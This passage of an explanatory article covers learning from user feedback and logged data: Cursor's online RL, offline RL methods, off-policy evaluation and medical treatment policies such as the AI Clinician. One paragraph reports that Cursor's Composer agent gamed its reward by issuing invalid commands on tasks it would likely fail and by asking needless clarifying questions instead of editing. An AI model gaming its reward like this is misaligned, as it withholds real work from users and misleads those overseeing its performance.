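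Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on users' reactions more directly. Its Tab model predicts the next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

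0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted.

Cursor releases a new version of its model and collects data from it every 1.5 to 2 hours, so the data come from a nearly current policy and need less correction than YouTube's. The company reports that the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions from unwanted suggestions.

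Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the hardest part of simulating this work is imitating the person who directs it. Cursor instead turns real users' reactions into rewards. It can release an improved version about every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests.

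In Cursor's A/B test, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses became 10.3% faster. Cursor does not report the number of users or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these small changes are.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded attempts in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid a negative score by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming less frequent and changed the reward. Such faults can affect real users before anyone notices them, although users' complaints can also help reveal them.

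### What quick reactions leave out

Every reward in these systems omits something that matters to the company or the public.

| System | What the reward counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Drivers' expected earnings over the next hours | Whether drivers and riders stay with the company |
| Eva | Infected travellers found | Infections prevented after they enter |
| YouTube | Clicks and watch time | Whether viewers later regret the time spent |
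| Amazon | Sales revenue minus the cost of orders | Customers who don't return after finding a product sold out |
| Meta | Clicks | Purchases |
| Cursor | Accepted edits and users' replies | Bugs that appear weeks later |

Jiang and colleagues say that Meta would prefer to measure purchases. Meta used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Predicting a delayed result from early reactions is possible, but it requires separate evidence that the prediction is accurate.

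Users will also react less often as tasks get longer. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour, but Cursor expects them to leave the agent working for several hours at a time. Jackson and colleagues think feedback on these longer tasks will be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. It will also be more out of date. If a task took a day and Cursor still released a new version every five hours, it would have replaced the model four times before the user judged the work.

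## Can an agent learn from records of past decisions?

The companies in the previous section kept collecting new data as their policies changed. A chemical plant may have years of records but no safe way to let a half-trained agent run its reactors. Researchers developed *offline reinforcement learning* for such cases. The agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past decisions and takes no actions of its own during training. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Levine, Kumar and colleagues hope that large logs can do for decision-making what large sets of examples did for image and speech recognition.

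Each entry in a log records a situation, the action someone took, the reward, and the situation that followed, written (s, a, r, s′). A program could replay Amazon's demand records with different decisions, but it can't do that with most logs because each entry shows only what followed the action taken.

An agent can still do better than the people or programs that produced the log. Suppose one production run started well and finished badly, another started badly and finished well, and both passed through the same temperature and pressure halfway. An agent that learns how valuable the halfway point is can join the good start to the good finish, even though no logged run had both. Researchers call this *stitching*. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so it can't favour the good halves.

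### Why untried actions look attractive

Many offline methods build on Q-learning, the method behind Loon's balloon controller. Q(s, a) stands for the agent's estimate of the reward still to come after action a in situation s. For each entry in the log, the agent calculates a target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

and moves Q(s, a) towards y. The maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next situation, because the agent expects to act as well as it can from then on.

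Some of those actions may not appear in the log. The invented example below is about a shop with unsold stock, and its values are in thousands of dollars.

| Action | Times in the log | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price | 800 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cut it by 10% | 200 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Cut it by half | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The network has no data on halving the price here, so its estimate of 3.0 is based on other situations. The maximum selects this estimate. If the shop earned 0.5 the week before, the target for that week's decision is 3.5 (with γ = 1) instead of the 2.7 that the best action would give. The error then spreads to the decision before that one.

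This can happen even when the guesses are right on average. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 2.0, and the network's guesses average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest of the ten guesses will average about 2.6.

An agent that could act would halve the price once, earn 1.2 and correct its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent never gets this correction. After training, its policy may prefer the actions it has the least data on.

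### Two remedies

*Conservative Q-learning*, which the 2020 paper introduced, lowers the values of actions that are rare or absent in the log. In its most common form, it minimises

α { E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a)] } + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

The last term is the ordinary Q-learning error. The expression log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so minimising it pushes down the highest values. The term after the minus sign is the average value of the logged actions, and subtracting it pushes those values up. α sets the strength of both effects.

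In the shop example, keeping the price, cutting it by 10% and halving it have 20%, 25% and 55% of the total of exp Q, but make up 80%, 20% and 0% of the log. The push on each action's value is α times the difference between these shares, and it is upward when the action's share of the log is larger. The value of keeping the price is therefore pushed up by 0.60α, while the values of the 10% cut and of halving the price are pushed down by 0.05α and 0.55α. The logged results keep the first two values near 2.0 and 2.2, but the log has no results for halving the price, so its value keeps falling.

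An agent that is too cautious returns to the old policy. Once the value of halving the price has fallen too low to affect the result, the values of keeping the price and cutting it by 10% settle at about 2.04 and 2.05 if α is 0.1, and the agent still chooses the cut. If α is 0.2, they settle at 2.07 and 1.93, and the agent keeps the price as before, although the cut did better in the log.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the method does not overestimate the average value of the policy it is learning. The required α shrinks as the log grows. In their tests, the learned policies often collected two to five times as much reward as those from earlier offline methods. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce the excess pessimism by using several recorded steps in each target instead of one.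 They report consistent improvements over single-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of test logs.

*Implicit Q-learning* never asks for the value of an untried action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a second learned function, V(s), which estimates the value of the better actions among those in the log. Training alternates between minimising two errors:

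- for V: E[ w (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ], where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below
- for Q: E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² ]

With τ at 0.5, V(s) is the plain average value of the logged actions, which is 2.04 in the shop. With τ at 0.9, values above V(s) count nine times as much as values below it, and V(s) rises to 2.14. At 0.99 it is 2.19, close to the best logged action's 2.2, and none of these calculations uses the false value of 3.0.

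The method needs two functions because good results can come from luck. If a shop by chance earned a lot after keeping its price, a single function that favoured high outcomes would overvalue that action. The error for Q averages over such chance events, and only the error for V favours the better actions.

Finally, the agent learns a policy by imitating the log with unequal weights. It maximises

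E[ exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) log π(a | s) ]

which is behaviour cloning when β is 0. With β at 10, each record of a 10% cut counts 7.4 times as much as a record of an unchanged price. The policy then chooses the cut 65% of the time, compared with 20% in the log.

Both methods have settings to choose, such as α, τ and β, and the best values differ from task to task. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that small changes to the implementation of implicit Q-learning, such as a different learning rate for the policy, lowered its total score by 14% to 17%. Researchers with a simulator can try each version and keep the best, but operators who turned to offline learning because they couldn't experiment on their plant can't test versions this way.

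### What the decision-maker saw

Neither remedy helps if the log lacks information that influenced the original decisions. Suppose an engineer listens for an unusual noise before deciding whether to run a machine at full speed or slow it down. The log contains the speed and any breakdown, but not the noise. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 shifts.

| | Shifts at full speed | Breakdowns | Shifts at reduced speed | Breakdowns |
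|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy machine | 20 | 10 (50%) | 180 | 54 (30%) |
| Quiet machine | 720 | 36 (5%) | 80 | 2.4 (3%) |
| As the log shows it | 740 | 46 (6%) | 260 | 56.4 (22%) |

Slowing a machine down reduces its risk of a breakdown by 40%, whether or not it is noisy. In the log, however, slow machines break down more than three times as often, because the engineer slowed the ones already in trouble. An agent trained on this log would learn to run every machine at full speed, and breakdowns would rise from about 10% of shifts to 14%.

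Statisticians call the noise a *hidden confounder*, a variable that affects both the decision and the result but is missing from the data. More records of the same kind would only make the agent more certain of the wrong answer. Conservative Q-learning would not correct the error, because it lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log, and both actions here are common.

If nobody can recover the missing variable, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly it influenced decisions and calculate the range of results consistent with the log, from worst to best. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops a way to do this for tasks that continue indefinitely. The range can become too wide to be useful when the missing variable may affect every decision. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved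 Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies cases where it mainly affects one decision out of many. In two simulated healthcare examples, the paper's worst-case calculation showed which conclusions would hold despite a missing variable.

Logs from automatic controllers are safer to learn from because they can include everything that influenced a decision. A program can use only its inputs, and engineers can store all of them. A manager may also rely on unrecorded information, such as a phone call, a customer's tone or a rumour about a competitor.

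### Estimating a policy's result before using it

Before anyone puts a new policy into use, they want to know how well it would do. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from data gathered under another policy. The standard method, *importance sampling*, weights each recorded attempt by the same kind of probability ratio that corrected YouTube's training data. For n recorded attempts with total rewards Rᵢ, the estimate is

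(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / πₒ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the new policy, πₒ is the old one, and Πₜ multiplies the ratios for all decisions in attempt i.

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by flipping a coin, and the new one has a fixed choice for every situation. At each decision, the ratio is 1/½ = 2 if the recorded action matches the new policy's choice and 0 if it doesn't. An attempt with ten decisions counts only if all ten match, which happens on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 records. With 20 decisions, it happens about once in a million. A company with 100,000 records would have about 98 usable ones for the ten-decision task, but for the 20-decision task it would have a 91% chance of having none.

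*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends checking the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of fully informative records that a log is worth for judging a given policy:

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The table compares the fixed policy with a more modest one that chooses its preferred action 60% of the time instead of 50%. Both start from 100,000 coin-flip records.

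| Decisions per attempt | Fixed policy | 60% policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 96,000 |
| 10 | 98 | 68,000 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 46,000 |
| 100 | Practically none | 2,000 |

A log can therefore be used to evaluate small changes to a policy over much longer sequences of decisions than complete replacements. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) is part of a line of research that estimates the effect of slight adjustments to current practice. A company could make one such adjustment, collect new data and then evaluate the next, but each round takes as long as the task.

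Other estimators reduce the noise without limiting the change. One multiplies only the ratios up to the moment of each reward, since later decisions can't affect it. Another, the *doubly robust* estimator, starts from a learned model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors. It is right on average if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are correct. Levine and colleagues warn that both are often still too noisy in practice. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that leaving out the later ratios does not always reduce the noise.

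A larger improvement is possible when the description of the current situation includes everything that affects the future. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) then avoids the long product by comparing how often the two policies reach each situation. If a shop's future depends only on which of 50 stock levels it has, the sequence of orders that led to that level doesn't matter, and the log only has to include each level and action often enough. Few business records describe a situation so completely. Without a complete description, the noise generally grows exponentially with the number of decisions, as *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* notes.

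All these estimators need the old policy to have had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. If the old policy always took the same action in a given situation, the ratio for any other action would have a zero denominator. More records from the same policy need not help, as *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains, because they will not contain the missing actions either. Search results and similar lists are a partial exception. A fixed ranking always puts the same item third, but only some users click on it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses this variation in clicks in place of variation in the ranking.

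If the old probabilities exist but nobody stored them, an analyst can estimate them from the log, as YouTube did. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimated probabilities often give more accurate results than the true ones. For example, if a fair coin happened to land heads 540 times in 1,000, using 0.54 instead of 0.5 corrects for the 40 extra heads.

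### When offline learning beats imitation

Given these difficulties, a company might prefer to train an agent to copy its best employees. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared copying with offline learning in theory and in simulated tasks. They found no general reason to expect offline learning to do better if the log comes from a perfect expert and the agent will face the same starting situations. Both methods fail in situations that the expert never reached.

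Offline learning should do better than cloning if only a few decisions are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it has to steer precisely through the doorway. Offline learning can use rewards to learn that most routes across the room are good enough, whereas cloning trains the robot to reproduce the expert's exact route everywhere. Offline learning should also gain from a mixture of good and bad decisions, because it can learn from logged mistakes what to avoid and how to recover. With suitably varied data, the guaranteed limit on its loss grows with the square root of the horizon, whereas the limit for cloning grows in proportion to the horizon.

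The table gives success rates on three simulated robot tasks. The expert data came from a program written to do the task, and the noisy data included failed attempts by a less reliable version. All the logs for a task were the same size.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, expert data | The same after tuning | Conservative Q-learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
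| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Without tuning, conservative Q-learning was no better than cloning overall. The researchers tuned it by checking the learned values for signs of over- and underfitting, which required no new attempts at the task. They add that this procedure does not solve every tuning problem. The differences were smaller on recordings of people controlling a simulated hand. Tuned offline learning scored 7 percentage points higher than cloning at hammering, 7 points lower at opening a door and about the same at handling a pen. Neither method ever moved an object to a target.

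The gains from noisy data are large, but the noise came from a program that varied its actions in useful ways. A company's log is more likely to contain the same few choices repeated thousands of times. The company could add variety by choosing at random between options that its staff consider equally acceptable.

### A billion recorded steps

If logs are easy to collect, one response to these problems is to collect more of them. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four difficult simulated tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Standard test logs have about a million steps. If each step took an hour, a billion steps would amount to about 114,000 years of work.

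The researchers removed most other difficulties by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images and a log that covered the necessary actions well. Even so, four standard methods, including implicit Q-learning and behaviour cloning, often stopped improving far below a 100% success rate. All four failed completely on the eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

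Park and colleagues traced much of the failure to the horizon. A Q-learning target contains the network's own estimate of the next value, which in turn depends on its estimate of the one after that. In a task of 4,096 steps, information about the final reward passes through 4,096 estimates, and each can add an error. To isolate this effect, they built a simulated combination lock, a chain of positions with two actions at each, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step targets with targets that add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate:

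y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁶³r₆₄ + γ⁶⁴V(s after 64 steps)

The longer targets cut the chain from 4,096 estimates to 64. As the lock grew, performance fell faster with one-step targets, and the learned values were much further from the true ones. But the network's errors against its own targets were similar in both cases, so a company watching only the training error would not notice the problem.

Targets that span several steps also improved results on many of the robot tasks. On other tasks, it helped to split the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses actions to reach it. A method called SHARSA combines both ideas. It learns from the log which intermediate goals are common, proposes several of them and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Only the family of methods built this way made real progress on all four tasks, though it mastered none of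 them completely.

The 64 rewards in a longer target come from actions the old policy chose. If those actions were poor, the agent underestimates what it could achieve by acting better along the way. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SHARSA assumes the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches. For slow tasks, this favours logs from people whose daily decisions are sound, even if their overall plans could be better.

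### Industrial records

Chemical engineers have strong reasons to train agents on logs, because trying a partly trained agent on a real plant is unsafe and expensive, and simulators miss some of a plant's behaviour (*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, 2025). *HOFLON* (2025) applies offline learning to two operations that operators find difficult, starting up a polymer reactor and switching a paper machine from one product to another. The method learns from past runs which combinations of conditions are feasible and what total reward each action is likely to bring, then searches for good actions while the process runs. It beat implicit Q-learning in both case studies, and its average result was better than the best run in the historical data. The paper presents this as a demonstration of potential, and two case studies can't show how often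 a plant's records would be good enough for the method to work.

The most common compromise combines records with a simulator. *PORL* (2026), which schedules jobs on factory machines, trains an agent in a simulator, where it can explore, and then adapts it offline to production data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that a scheduling agent could learn well even from random schedules, because they covered so many possibilities. Real factories don't schedule jobs at random, so the paper suggests mixing records from different past policies or exploring in a tested digital model, which a factory without suitable logs would still have to build.

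Confirmed use in production is rare. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites one of the few reported cases of an agent trained offline and then deployed, in this case to control data-centre cooling. Rawat found that many papers described as "real-world" report only results from a simulator or from past data. Companies that use reinforcement learning usually confine it to one part of an existing system. Meta's advertising bidder, for example, adjusts the settings of an older controller instead of replacing it. This narrow role keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the records are most reliable.

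### Records of language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents would like to reuse their large stores of past trajectories, because running the software environments is costly. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts each recorded trajectory into separate decisions. At each decision, the model reads the recorded history and writes its own next response, and a teacher model provides the training signal. The method also compares the advantages of different steps to keep training stable. The model improved at simulated household tasks, online shopping and answering questions with a search tool, and it lost fewer of its other abilities than a model that imitated the records. Each training step was at least 4.7 times as fast as in a comparable method that needed live environments.

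Training never reveals what the model's new response would have led to, because the next decision starts again from the recorded history. Information about consequences has to come from the teacher or the old records. This saves a lot of waiting on a slow task, but the result depends on how well the teacher understands the work.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines past records with a small amount of real practice. The model starts from unfinished programming attempts in the records and writes one new version of the program from each, which tests then score. This raised the scores of two 8-billion-parameter models on a programming benchmark by up to 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points, and matched two methods in which the model practises whole conversations. It works because a programmer can usually repair an earlier mistake in the next version, so scoring a single step is enough.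 In a business project, a poor early decision may not be repairable in one step, and no test can score the next step immediately.

### Checking a log before training

A company can check fairly easily whether its records are likely to be useful. To measure coverage, it can count how often the records contain the actions a better policy might take in each common type of situation. If 5% of 100,000 records contain such an action at a given decision, 5,000 records provide information about that action. If the new policy has to take an unusual action three times in a row, each with a 5% chance under the old policy, only about 12 records will contain the whole sequence.

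The log should also store the probability of each action at the time of the decision. Human decision-makers usually have no such number, but an analyst can estimate it from similar cases. Companies that control their own logging can plan these probabilities in advance. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that the choice of probabilities strongly affects the accuracy of later estimates when data are limited. Adding a little randomness to decisions may therefore avoid the need for a long experiment later.

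To find out whether the observations are complete, the company has to talk to the people who made the decisions. If they regularly relied on something the log lacks, the company can start recording it or leave those decisions to people. Records of a firm's yearly strategy would do badly on all three counts, because they contain few decisions, no probabilities and little of what the directors knew.

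Even a good log can't replace a trial. In a *shadow test*, the new policy chooses actions that nobody carries out, which reveals forbidden or absurd choices but not their results. A randomised trial can then compare the new policy with current practice on a limited number of cases, with the old policy ready to take over. A company would need nearly 400 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. If each attempt takes three months and all can run at once, the trial takes three months, compared with 125 years for the illustrative training run.

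## What has learning from medical records achieved?

Hospitals have strong reasons to learn from existing records. Doctors can't ethically give patients random treatments to see what happens, and a patient may die or recover weeks after the decisions that mattered. Intensive care units also record vital signs, test results and drug doses around the clock.

Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When a patient's blood pressure falls, doctors first give fluids through a drip and then vasopressors, which raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In septic shock, fluids alone no longer keep the pressure up. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40% and notes that doctors still debate how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

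### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn this balance is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented in 2018. They trained it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. A program sorted the 48 measurements at each step into one of 750 typical conditions, or states.
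2. An action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. The program counted how often each action had led from one state to another, and ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times. The resulting table served as a simple simulator.
4. A patient who survived for 90 days earned a reward of 100, and a patient who died earned −100. The program then found the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

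The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. Using importance sampling, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and that of the learned policy at 84.5. They also found that death rates were lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

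The estimate looks less convincing when converted to a death rate. Rewards lost 1% of their value at each step, and a typical stay in such data lasts about 13 steps, so a death rate m corresponds to a value of roughly 0.99¹³ × (100 − 200m). The doctors' value of 56.9 therefore corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, close to the recorded 16%, and the policy's 84.5 to about 2%. It is hard to believe that different doses of two familiar kinds of treatment would prevent almost nine in ten deaths.

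### Where the estimate could go wrong

A few months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had described several ways to get such results by mistake. Its co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and another developer of the AI Clinician. The group trained similar policies on the Boston records and found that these policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so the algorithm overestimated the benefit of minimal treatment, which had almost never been tried on them.

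The estimates also relied on very few patients. Only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data had received the treatment that the learned policy recommended at every step. These patients were not typical, since their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid discarding patients whose doctors departed from the AI Clinician's recommendations. They assumed that it follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 24 actions. This changes little because, if doctors were equally likely to choose either of two actions, a patient who received the recommended one counts about 2,400 times as much as one who received the other, and the factor applies again at every step.

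Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, warned that in the published results, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method scores such a policy only on the healthiest patients, those who needed no drugs. They added that the AI Clinician could not benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. The reply shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to do nothing, but it also confirms that a policy can score well because of which patients it is judged on. The 25 short-stay patients suggest that this can also happen to policies that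 do prescribe drugs.

The low death rates among patients whose doses matched the recommendations are also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, and found the lowest rates where the gap was zero. They got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will tend to match the doses that survivors received.

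Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so if a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the summary of that step may show a normal pressure alongside a dose of the drug. An agent could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

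The recommended treatment also depended on the random starting point used to sort patients into states. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the sorting into 100 states from different starting points, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the first policy only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

To defend their model, Komorowski and colleagues used it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. This confirms that the model reproduces what happened under ordinary treatment, but not that it predicts outcomes under a different one. They also showed that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the rest.

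Some of the criticism is weaker than the rest. Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, and reported that it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. As Komorowski and colleagues pointed out, this was a different model trained on much sicker patients, and a single case is weak evidence. They also wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. *AI clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the team had planned to try it in British hospitals. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later used it as the basis for studying how clinicians respond to such advice.

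### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of a narrower question, when to add a second vasopressor in septic shock. Doctors usually treat the condition with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established when they should add it. The researchers learned a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

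The design avoided some of the AI Clinician's weaknesses. It used one-hour steps, and the agent decided only whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a substance in the blood that tends to rise in severe shock), norepinephrine dose and an organ failure score, so the agent got some feedback before the final outcome.

| At the 227 hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
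|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score at that point (0–24) | 9 | 7 |

When doctors acted as the rule would have, their patients had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%), after adjusting for recorded differences. The estimated reward was also higher under the rule than under the doctors' decisions, but the estimate for the 628 Californian test patients alone was too uncertain to show a difference.

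This comparison can't show that the rule saves lives, because nobody assigned doctors to follow it and a hidden confounder may explain the difference. For example, a well-staffed unit might start vasopressin early and also drain infected wounds early. The records did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

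They calculated that such a hidden factor could explain the entire result if it changed both the chance that doctors followed the rule and the patient's risk of death by a factor of 1.46, beyond the effects of the recorded variables. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Differences of that size between hospital teams seem quite possible.

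The result also depended on the settings. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. Each change produces a different rule, so even a real benefit could shrink, but a hospital would not know in advance which settings to trust. Few patients received exactly the recommended care. Among the 2,362 patients whose doctors started vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

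The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, though those trials did not test this rule. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce the model in hospitals.

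### Insulin dosing and the grades of evidence

Insulin dosing has come further. A patient's blood sugar responds within hours and nurses measure it several times a day, so doctors can quickly correct a poor dose. The research on it also shows the different grades of evidence that a learned treatment policy can have:

- A *retrospective estimate* uses old records to calculate how patients would have done under the policy.
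- *Clinician-rated advice* means that experts judge the policy's recommendations or compare them with their own. This can expose absurd advice, but it measures agreement with experts rather than patients' health.
- In a *feasibility study*, doctors use the system on a few patients, often without a comparison group. It can show that the system is practical and not obviously dangerous.
- In a *randomised trial*, chance decides which patients the system helps to treat, so hidden differences between the groups tend to even out.

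Wang, Liu and colleagues took one system through the first three grades in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023). They used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to train a model that predicts a patient's blood sugar at seven points in the day. A second model was trained to choose doses for these simulated patients while also imitating doctors' doses, which kept its choices within a reasonable range. The simulated patients were only roughly accurate, with an average error in predicted blood sugar of 2.1 mmol/L, about a third of the width of the target range of 3.9 to 10.0.

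An expert panel then set doses for 40 patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. For another 45 patients, experts who did not know where each plan came from preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's about 64% of the time.

Sixteen patients received insulin for five days under the system's guidance. Doctors checked its recommendations and adopted 90% of them. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar. However, these patients had entered hospital to get their blood sugar under control, and there was no comparison group, so much of the improvement might have happened under ordinary care.

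A randomised trial of a system that gives the same kind of advice followed in 2025. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports that 149 adults received doses guided by either the system or senior specialists. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of such trials, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time over five days in the system's group and 73.6% in the specialists' group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 percentage points worse with the system to 8.0 better, so the system was about as good as the specialists, and possibly better. The review describes the system only as driven by machine learning, so the trial supports computer-assisted dosing in general more than reinforcement learning in particular.

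Another insulin system, GLUCOSE, learned offline from the records of 5,228 heart surgery patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports that GLUCOSE achieved a better estimated reward than the doctors, and that clinicians rated it as highly as senior colleagues or higher.

| System | Decision | Highest grade of evidence | Result |
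|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | Retrospective estimate | Estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for doctors |
| Vasopressin rule | When to add vasopressin | Retrospective estimate | 19% lower odds of death when doctors' actions matched the rule |
| GLUCOSE | Insulin after heart surgery | Clinician-rated advice | Comparable to senior clinicians or better |
| Wang and colleagues' system | Insulin in type 2 diabetes | Feasibility study | Lower blood sugar in 16 patients, with no comparison group |
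| System in the 2025 trial | Insulin in type 2 diabetes | Randomised trial | Not inferior to senior specialists; use of reinforcement learning unclear |

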